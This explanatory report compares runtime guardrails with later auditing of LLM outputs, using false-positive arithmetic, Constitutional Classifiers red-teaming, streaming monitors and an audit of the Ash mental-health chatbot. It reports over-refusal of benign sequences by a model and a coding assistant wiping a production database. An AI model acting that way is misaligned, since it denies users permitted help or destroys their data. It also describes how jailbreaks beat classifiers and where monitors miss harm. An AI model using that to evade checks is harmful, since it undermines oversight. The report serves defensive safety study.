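# Blocking LLM outputs at runtime or auditing them afterwards, and the cost of false positives

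## How LLM outputs are checked, and why rare harms produce many false alarms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public generally add a guardrail, a separate program or model that checks what goes into or comes out of the LLM. In runtime enforcement, the operator places this check between the LLM and the user, where it can stop or change an answer before it arrives. In asynchronous auditing, the operator delivers every answer immediately, and software, people or both review the records later. An operator can do both. Checks make mistakes, though, and those mistakes affect different people under the two designs.

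For example, a parent might ask a health assistant, "My three-year-old may have swallowed some paracetamol tablets. How many are dangerous, and what do I do now?" Someone planning to harm themselves might use several of the same words, so a runtime guardrail could mistake the message for a self-harm request and stop the exchange. According to *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the system usually then replaces the answer with a stock line such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". The parent would not see the LLM's answer, which may have told them to ring a poison centre or the emergency services at once.

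With auditing, the parent gets the answer within seconds. Software stores the exchange and flags it overnight, and a nurse reads it the next morning. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the nurse's time. But if the answer misstated what dose is dangerous, the nurse finds out after the parent has acted.

### Where a check can run

The earliest point to check is the input, before the LLM writes anything. Stopping a request here also saves the computation needed to answer it, as Wang and colleagues note. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on guardrails for live answers, notes that an input check has the whole question to work with, while a check on the output often has to judge half-written text. But an input check is made without the answer, which is a serious gap in medicine. An alarming question, like the parent's, can have a safe and useful answer, and the LLM can give a wrong number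 in reply to a bland question about the usual dose for a toddler.

A check on the finished answer can use both the question and the answer, so it could let the parent's question through if the reply is sound. But LLMs write in tokens, fragments of about a word each, and many chat products show each token as it is generated. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off. If the system shows the text immediately, the user has read the harmful part before the system withdraws it. If the system holds the text until the check is done, every user waits, including those whose questions were harmless.

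A guardrail can instead check the answer as it streams. Running it after every token is the earliest possible check, but it means judging fragments. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the guardrail at the end of each sentence and holds the text in a hidden buffer until it passes. While the LLM writes its third sentence into the buffer, the guardrail judges the text up to the end of the second. The user has to wait for the first sentence, but there is no further delay if the guardrail keeps pace. Across five test sets, the guardrail caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

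A guardrail that runs ten times on one answer as it is generated has ten chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as wrongly flagged if any of its partial versions trips the guardrail, and by that count their guardrail flags 7.41% of safe answers. Guardrails built for complete text can do much worse. On one test set, WildGuard-7B had an F1 score of 95.4% on finished answers (F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are right), but it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point when it checked partial versions. The set contains a large share of harmful-sounding questions, so these figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary users would experience. They still show that a guardrail's score on finished text is a bad guide to its behaviour on unfinished text.

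Some LLMs can act by calling other software. A hospital assistant, for example, might propose writing a dose into a medication chart. A check can then examine the proposed action before the tool call runs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for coding agents this way. The monitor received the actions one at a time, without seeing later ones, and had to raise its flag before the action ran. The paper cites a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during what should have been a routine migration. A check on the proposed deletion could in principle have prevented the loss, while a review of the logs could only have explained it afterwards.

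The stored record is the last point, and it holds the most. The reviewer has the complete conversation, perhaps the user's later ones too, and as much time as the operator will pay for. Context matters a good deal in health. OpenAI, in a post on how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, notes that some risk becomes clear only over time, from signals spread across messages. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, met such a case when they reviewed 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A user had explained some private terms for self-harm, and the classifier that runs during the conversation did not fire on later messages that used only those terms. (A runtime check can also take in the whole conversation so far, though it cannot take in what the user has yet to write.)

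*PreAct-Bench* (2026), however, describes a review of complete records as retrospective, meaning that it finds harm that has already happened. Such a review may still keep the next parent from getting the same wrong dose.

### Blocks, refusals and broken checks

The parent who reads "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" cannot tell which part of the system produced it. It may be a wrongful block, in which a separate guardrail flags a legitimate exchange and withholds the answer, or an over-refusal, in which the LLM itself declines a legitimate request.

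The operator can often tell whether a filter blocked an output or the model itself refused. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports an evaluation that sent mental-health transcripts to GPT-5.2 for scoring through an intermediary service. The output came back cut short, with a status code that identified a content filter as the cause. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening software for biological design, the refusals came from the models themselves. The study gave several LLMs the same kind of test, with 200 biological sequences each, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of the 100 benign sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them.

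That study's error rates also exclude the refusals, because they cover only the sequences that a model screened. The same omission can occur in a live service, where an operator who counts only guardrail blocks will miss every over-refusal and may conclude that few legitimate users are denied help when many are. The remedies also differ, since a wrongful block calls for a better guardrail or different settings, while an over-refusal calls for changes to the model's training or instructions.

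A check can also crash, time out or give no verdict. Strictly, a "fail-open" system lets the exchange through when this happens, while a "fail-closed" system stops it. Some writers also call a check "fail-open" if it records or alerts but never stops an exchange, but "log-only monitoring" is a clearer name for that.

### False positives, misses and the threshold

Even a working check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate exchange that the check flags as harmful, as with the parent's question. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful exchange that the check does not flag. The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate exchanges that the check flags.

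A flag is usually based on a score. The guardrail of Yu and colleagues computes the probability that the text so far is unsafe and flags the text when that probability reaches a set value, called the operating threshold. This threshold can be hard to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Taiwan, notes that guardrails built on LLMs tend to give only a verdict, with the threshold already fixed. To vary the threshold, the study had to estimate the probability behind each verdict.

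No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap. Suppose the parent's message scores 0.6, and a message from a person planning an overdose, in nearly the same words, also scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.7 flags neither. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged exchanges, so misses can only fall or stay level, and false positives can only rise or stay level. If the threshold is low enough to flag everything, the check misses nothing but is useless. A footnote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of calling everything with a big red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also includes Rudolph the reindeer.

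The review of Ash shows how much the threshold for flagging a conversation can change the workload. An LLM judged each stored conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In a batch of 10,000 conversations, it flagged 576 at least once. Requiring flags in three of the four runs, as the reviewers did for a later batch, would have reduced that number to 258. Reviewers found no case among the other 318 in which Ash had failed to offer crisis help. The stricter threshold would therefore have saved work on that batch without missing any failure they found, but nobody could have known this without first reading those 318 conversations.

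Li and colleagues, whose monitor stops an answer after a chosen number of harmful tokens, argue that the service provider should set the sensitivity to suit its situation. A provider most worried about misses may accept a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones pass. Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time requires a better check, one that gives the two overdose messages different scores.

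### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Even a very good check produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Explaining why requires two more terms. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged exchanges that are actually harmful, and reviewers care about it because it is the probability that a given flag is correct.

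In an illustrative case, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A check catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, but its false-positive rate of 0.05% means it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Of its roughly 595 flags, 16% are correct. If the false-positive rate were 0.38%, the check would flag about 3,800 legitimate exchanges, and 2.4% of its flags would be correct.

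| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Legitimate exchanges flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful exchanges that the check catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

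$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When $b$ is tiny, $1-b$ is almost 1, and the false-positive term is much larger than the other. Catching more of the harm therefore barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the check in the example caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95, that share would go from 16% to just under 17% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The absence of a flag is very informative, however, because only five of the 999,405 exchanges that pass the original check are harmful.

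The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in a computer system's logs. Axelsson's opening example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that nearly all the positive results are errors. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they estimate that chance from the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

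For the security case, he imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Suppose the detector catches every intrusive record. If its false-alarm rate is one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are correct; if the rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% are. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. He acknowledged that the inputs were his own assumptions, and the result depends on them. He added that the arithmetic would change if intrusions made up 30% or more of activity.

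How rare harmful conversations with an LLM are depends on the service and on what one counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and says such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. Such messages are not themselves harmful exchanges, but their rate matches the worked example's base rate of 100 in a million. The rate is higher on a chatbot meant for people in distress, such as Ash. Clinicians who read a random sample of 600 Ash conversations found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six, or 1%. The LLM judge had flagged all six and five others, for a positive predictive value of 54.5%. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's developer, had chosen a threshold that favours catching cases, since clinicians would read the flagged conversations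 anyway. Six cases are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy precisely. But if its false-positive rate of 0.84% held at a base rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 8,400 conversations in a million, and only about 1% of its flags would be right.

Test results can mislead for the same reason. Researchers often build test sets that are half harmful and half harmless, where a poor check can look tolerable. One of the monitors in *StepShield*, a list of 847 text patterns, caught 86% of the bad runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones. On a half-and-half set, slightly more than half of its flags are right. At a base rate of 8.1%, still far above those in the health examples, Felicia and colleagues calculate that 8.9% are right. For their best monitor, an LLM with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, the share of correct flags drops from about 94% to 60%.

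False positives cluster on certain kinds of question, which a single rate for a whole service doesn't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder, more specialised set. The parent's question about paracetamol probably belongs with the second kind. It shares vocabulary with the harm the check is meant to find, so its chance of being wrongly blocked may be many times the operator's published average.

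Under runtime enforcement, the 500 false positives in the worked example are 500 legitimate questions that went unanswered. Under auditing, all 500 are answered, but the false positives add to the reviewers' workload. In the journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson looked at how people respond to false alarms, using studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The studies suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At the illustrative rate of 0.05%, 84% of the warnings are false. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, found that acting on every alarm was too costly and that ignoring the alarms was pointless, and proposed rules for waiting before the operator responds.

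## The case for blocking before the answer is delivered

The argument for runtime enforcement starts from harms that nobody can undo and that only a check before delivery could have prevented. An operator can delete a leaked patient record from its own systems, but not from the inbox of a stranger who has received it. A doctor can correct a wrong dose in a chart, but only before somebody gives the drug. Someone who has read working instructions for making a nerve agent will still know them after the operator closes their account.

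The case is easiest to make for knowledge that could help one person kill many. Logging answers for later review would be a weak safeguard, because a single delivered answer may be enough to enable an attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses runtime classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 post on *Constitutional Classifiers* links them to the company's deployment policy, which allowed it to release a model with dangerous abilities in these fields if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

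For LLMs that use tools, the argument for blocking is about actions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that change files, send messages and carry out transactions. Like the monitors in *StepShield*, the guardrail judges each proposed action before it runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for benign tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Checking actions before they run can clearly prevent harm, but the effect on legitimate tasks varies a great deal with the setting.

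### What a monitor can enforce

Well before LLMs, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed which rules this kind of check can enforce on a running program. The simplest monitor examines one action at a time and can only stop the program. It can base its decision on everything the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later.

Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a narrow technical term for rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. "Never email a patient's record to an unapproved address" is a safety property, and the monitor enforces it by stopping the program just before it sends the email. "Answer every question eventually" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long the user has waited, so there is never a moment when the monitor should step in.

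Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the definition in symbols. Let $P$ be the set of all action sequences that comply with a rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every sequence $x$ outside $P$,

$$\exists n\ \forall y:\quad x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

In words, $x$ has an opening stretch of $n$ actions that no continuation $y$ can rescue.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor can enforce more than this if it can also hold back an action and reinsert it later. They called such a monitor an edit automaton. It can check how a sequence of actions turns out before letting any of them happen.

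In a July 2026 preprint, Ray examines what remains of this theory when an LLM agent proposes tool calls that take effect immediately and irreversibly. The guardrail here is a gate that must allow, block or replace each action before it runs. Ray requires that the gate let through no sequence that breaks the rule and never block or alter one that complies. Given perfect answers to the factual questions it depends on, the gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the rule still holds.

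Ray's example of a rule the gate cannot enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. The gate, however, has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money has already been sent. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have followed the rule by confirming.

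An operator who is free to change the rule can require confirmation before payment. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, which a gate can enforce. A hospital does much the same when it has a second nurse check a high-risk drug before the first nurse gives it.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. For example, if a confirmation must arrive within an hour of a payment, a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, an operator cannot stop a user from reading an answer that is already on the screen, and can at most record that it was there.

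Ray's theorem assumes that checks always give the right answer, which is one of two assumptions that limit how far it supports real guardrails. The paper's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can add up the day's transfers and compare the total with a cap, but it can less reliably tell whether an email contains personal information, because that takes a judgement that may be wrong.

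Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, to a fallible judge. For any tolerated rate of misses, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of wrongful blocks, and no combination of rules or models using the same information can go below it. More information can lower that minimum. An operator can calibrate the gate to keep misses below a chosen limit, but if the judge is poor enough, the only way to meet the limit may be to block everything. Logs from an agent running without a gate may not be enough to predict how the gate will perform, because a blocked agent may try something else.

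The other assumption is that a block has no effect on the outside world. Ray acknowledges that the theorem leaves out the delay a block causes and any retries that follow. This is reasonable for payments, where a blocked transfer leaves the money in the account, but not for the parent who asks about paracetamol, because the child's condition may change while the parent looks for help elsewhere. The theory shows that some harms need a check before delivery, but not that blocking is the safe choice whenever the check is inconclusive.

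### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's system is the best-documented attempt to build such a check for a widely used LLM. It begins with a "constitution", a written list of rules about what content to allow. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude then uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. For variety, the developers translate the examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards.

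The developers use these synthetic examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's question, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. The developers also train both on harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. When a new kind of misuse appears, they can amend the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised compute costs by 23.7%.

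Machine-written prompts are a limited test because a person can keep adjusting an attack until it works. Anthropic therefore also paid for red-teaming, in which people tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first exercise, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, with up to $15,000 on offer, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten questions. However, the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical and was expensive to run.

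A public demonstration followed in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least the first of eight questions spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier to beat than a live service, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both points are fair, but a determined attacker in the real world has more than a week.

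### The 2026 version

The 2026 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It judges the question by itself, then judges the answer together with the question, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. An answer that looks innocent by itself may look different beside the question that prompted it. This is a practical example of Ray's point that more information can reduce errors. The exchange classifier applies a larger model to the answers than the old output classifier did, and total computation rose by half.

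To reduce compute, the developers first screen every exchange with a lightweight classifier. It passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. The developers set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming.

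If the second-stage classifier takes one unit of computation per exchange, the first-stage classifier takes about a third of a unit. The first stage runs on every exchange and the second on 10% of them, so the average exchange takes $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$ units, 77% of which goes to the first stage. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from using two stages, since the updated second-stage classifier used three times less computation even by itself.

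Most of the remaining cost came from running a separate model on every exchange, and the next step removed it. As an LLM writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constant learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model the paper uses as an example, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

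Training a probe to judge unfinished text takes some care, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. The developers instead average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, to give $\bar z_t$, and weight each position in training by

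$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'})}.$$

Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the shared paragraph can keep its low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and so a large penalty. This is the right priority for a streamed answer, where one flag cuts off the rest. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer. The method addresses the same difficulty WildGuard-7B had with unfinished text.

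The probe came close to the compute-intensive classifier at catching jailbreaks, but it flagged more benign scientific questions, which would be worrying if it alone determined what a nurse or a toxicologist could ask. In the final system, it only selects about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer look. For those, the system combines the raw scores of the probe and the compute-intensive classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination beat either one alone in tests, probably because they tend to make different mistakes.

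Red-teamers tested each design with eight forbidden questions. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Relative computation | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
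| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier, then costly one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation the model itself uses. This fits with the older figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

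The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which they found after 30 hours. But the difference between one vulnerability and two, or even five, could easily be due to chance.

Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks. None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These classifiers therefore seem to make attacks much slower and rarer. For weapons knowledge, that may be very valuable, because it stops people who lack the skill or patience.

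### Does checking slow the service?

A common objection to runtime enforcement is that it makes every user wait longer. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Persona Guardrail* that the system they built for customer-facing assistants at Uber adds this delay. The system checks each request before the assistant acts and each response before the user receives it, so neither check can run in the background.

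The guardrail model added little delay in a load test. The median call took about 20 to 25 milliseconds, and nine out of ten finished within about 60. At the heaviest load tested, the slowest 1% took more than 104 milliseconds. These times are for a single call, and each exchange needs two. They also exclude the network and the rest of the application.

The system is fast mainly because the model produces only one token, meaning allow or block, and because about 93% of the model's input is a fixed set of instructions that the system processes once and reuses. The system also rejects overlong prompts, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the model. That limit could be a nuisance in a health service, where people paste in long discharge letters.

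Pal and colleagues compared five models for use as a guardrail. The fastest approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, so they chose a slightly slower one that approved 99% to 100%. They also tried commercial models over the internet, but these could not reliably answer within 100 milliseconds. An operator that wants that speed will probably have to run the guardrail on its own hardware.

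Zheng and colleagues' guardrail takes about 600 milliseconds per call, ten times as long as Uber's. It writes a structured diagnosis of nearly 200 tokens, while Uber's writes a single token. AgentDojo tasks needed 4.2 calls on average, which added 2.5 seconds. This was 7% of the total time, because an agent working through several steps is already slow. Few people would object to that delay if it kept a wrong dose out of a patient's chart.

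At the slow end, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested a system for security analysts in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. The system uses an off-the-shelf toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, with an LLM that reads alerts from computer networks. The median request took 14.14 seconds with the guardrails and 0.31 seconds without them. An allowed request needs three LLM calls in a row, one to check the input, one to write the answer and one to check the output. A blocked request took only about half a second because it skipped the later calls, so legitimate users waited longest.

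The comparison makes guardrails look slower than they need to be. The 0.31 seconds without guardrails covers only a yes-or-no classification, not a full answer, and everything ran on one Apple computer. If the three calls took equal time, a full answer without guardrails would have taken almost five seconds, and the guardrails would have tripled the wait instead of multiplying it by 46. Koutidis and colleagues still conclude that the delay rules out uses such as login checks, where someone needs an immediate decision. They consider it acceptable where a person approves each action anyway. With the guardrails, the share of attacks the system caught rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false positive in 1,000 benign log lines.

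They also tried to speed up the system with a small model that sent only suspicious requests through the full set of checks. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58.0%. When they had the full system check everything the small model had cleared, the share recovered to 95.0% and the time saving disappeared.

Anthropic's cascade has the same structure but avoided this loss because its developers tuned the first classifier, which uses less compute, to miss very little harm. The second classifier can correct the first one's false positives but not its misses, which never reach the second stage. An operator that adds a quick filter to save time should therefore measure the filter's misses first.

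These measurements weaken the objection but do not eliminate it. A small, purpose-built guardrail adds a delay that few users would notice. Chaining several calls to a general-purpose LLM can make a service slow enough to be unpleasant to use, but it is easier to set up for a small clinic or start-up without engineers to spare.

Users notice delays more when a service streams its answers, because they see a late start or a pause in the middle. When a service shows only finished answers, users already expect to wait several seconds and don't notice another 60 milliseconds. With streaming, the input check must finish before the LLM writes its first word, or the system must hold back the opening until the check is done. Output checks must then keep up with the LLM as it writes.

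Suppose an LLM writes a sentence every half second and a guardrail checks the sentences one after another before release. A 60-millisecond check finishes well before the next sentence is ready, but a 600-millisecond check falls a tenth of a second further behind with each sentence, so after 20 sentences the text is more than two seconds late.

Probes largely avoid the problem, because computing their scores adds almost no work per token. But when a probe sends an exchange to a slower classifier, the system must either pause the text or keep sending it until the classifier returns a result. The 2026 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper gives figures for computation but not for delay, so the length of such a pause is unclear. A system that keeps sending text can, like Schneider's monitor, stop further output but not retract what it has already sent. A buffer like that of Yu and colleagues gives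 the system some of the power of an edit automaton, but it delays the text.

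## The case for auditing after delivery

The main argument for auditing is that a false positive wastes a reviewer's time instead of depriving a user of an answer. An operator who audits can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than one who blocks. Auditing also allows slower checks. The LLM judge that reviewed conversations with the chatbot Ash read each one four times under instructions several pages long, which would be hard to do while a distressed person waited for a reply.

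In those instructions, Stamatis and colleagues call false positives "deeply harmful", because a crisis warning jars someone who is not suicidal and damages their trust. That applies to warnings the user sees, but only the reviewer sees a false flag in an audit.

Messages are also easier to judge with the whole conversation available. "I can't do this anymore" may be about a job or about being alive, and later messages, which a runtime check cannot see, often make clear which. The Ash judge had to read the entire session and consider how it began, developed and ended.

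Auditing also shows how a system behaves with real users, whereas researchers often test mental-health chatbots on simulated ones. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used an LLM to play users with 30 different profiles in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations. These tests put every chatbot in the same situations and endanger nobody. But Stamatis and colleagues point out that simulated users can be unrealistically agreeable. Fixed tests can also become too easy. On one published set of plainly unsafe requests, Ash and six general-purpose models all responded appropriately almost every time, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

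Records of real use can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes such a fault in BEACON, a model (not an LLM) that predicts organ failure in intensive care in Bern. The average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when a patient's last laboratory test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for recovery when it only reflected old data. The developers' earlier tests had left out the time points where this happened. A check on each score as it appeared would probably have missed the fault too, since a low score is not suspicious by itself.

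In the same records, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching the patient closely. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms.

### The audit of Ash

Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, already had two safeguards running during conversations. It had trained the chatbot to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, such as the US crisis line, 988. A separate classifier also monitored the user's messages. When it confirmed a suicide risk, the app let the conversation continue but displayed a banner with crisis resources and monitored the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns.

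Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They used the LLM judge, which they had calibrated against psychologists' ratings, to flag signs of suicide risk or self-harm. They compared its flags with the classifier's and set aside the conversations that both had flagged. Two psychologists read the rest, and a third settled disagreements. A conversation counted as a failure if the risk was real and neither the banner nor the chatbot had offered crisis resources.

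| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the runtime classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk cases | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves but offered no crisis resources, although the user had received some a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge had gone away. Counting all three as failures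 is strict, and a person had to read the conversations to see how much they differed in seriousness.

The audit also found that the runtime classifier had missed all 80 confirmed cases. Its overall miss rate is unknown because the clinicians did not read the 456 conversations that both it and the judge had flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed 15% of the cases the judge found. If some were false alarms, it missed a larger share. The chatbot still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

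Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three failures among the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Many of those conversations involved no risk, so the failure rate among the 80 people at risk whom the classifier missed is more useful for judging how well the chatbot works as a backup. Three of those 80 people, or 3.75%, received no crisis resources.

### What the judge may have missed

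Clinicians had read only the conversations that the judge flagged, so they would not have seen any failure it missed. To look for such failures, Stamatis and colleagues gave clinicians a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without showing them the judge's or the classifier's decisions. The judge had flagged all six risk cases in this sample and five of the other 594 conversations. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six risk cases.

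Six out of six sounds perfect, but the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, runs from 54.1% to 100%. A judge that caught only 54.1% of cases would still catch six in a row with probability

$$0.541^6 \approx 0.025,$$

or about one time in 40. Six successes are too few to rule out a judge that poor. The estimate for harmless conversations is much tighter because there were 594 of them. The judge correctly left 99.2% of those unflagged, with an interval from 98.1% to 99.7%.

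The small number of cases also limits what we can learn about Ash from the sample. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in 600 conversations and estimated that at most about 0.5% of all conversations fail. They used the rule of three, by which an event that never occurs in $n$ trials probably has a true rate below $3/n$. But 594 of the 600 conversations involved no risk and could not have failed. Help was offered in all six of the others, so the share of at-risk users who are offered help could also be as low as 54%.

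A larger sample would settle the matter. With 60 cases and no misses, the lower end of the interval would be about 94%, but at one case per 100 conversations, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations to find that many cases.

Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, which also paid for part of the research, and outsiders cannot check the transcripts because they are too sensitive to publish. An independent audit would be valuable because the evidence in this field conflicts. *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a Hindustan Times article, describes a 2025 study in which therapy chatbots did worse than general-purpose models on basic safety, but Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash produced less harmful content than all six general-purpose models they tested.

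Users who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who refuse, for example in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product. The audit covered only suicide risk and self-harm, and it would need new instructions and new checks by clinicians before anyone could use it for delusions or eating disorders. Every user in the study also had the protection of the runtime classifier, so the results support adding an audit to other safeguards but cannot show that an audit alone would be enough.

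### How much reviewers can read

In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if at least one of four runs flagged it. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December Stamatis and colleagues required three flags. The number of conversations to read fell from 276 to 68, and the share that were real cases rose from 16% to 51%.

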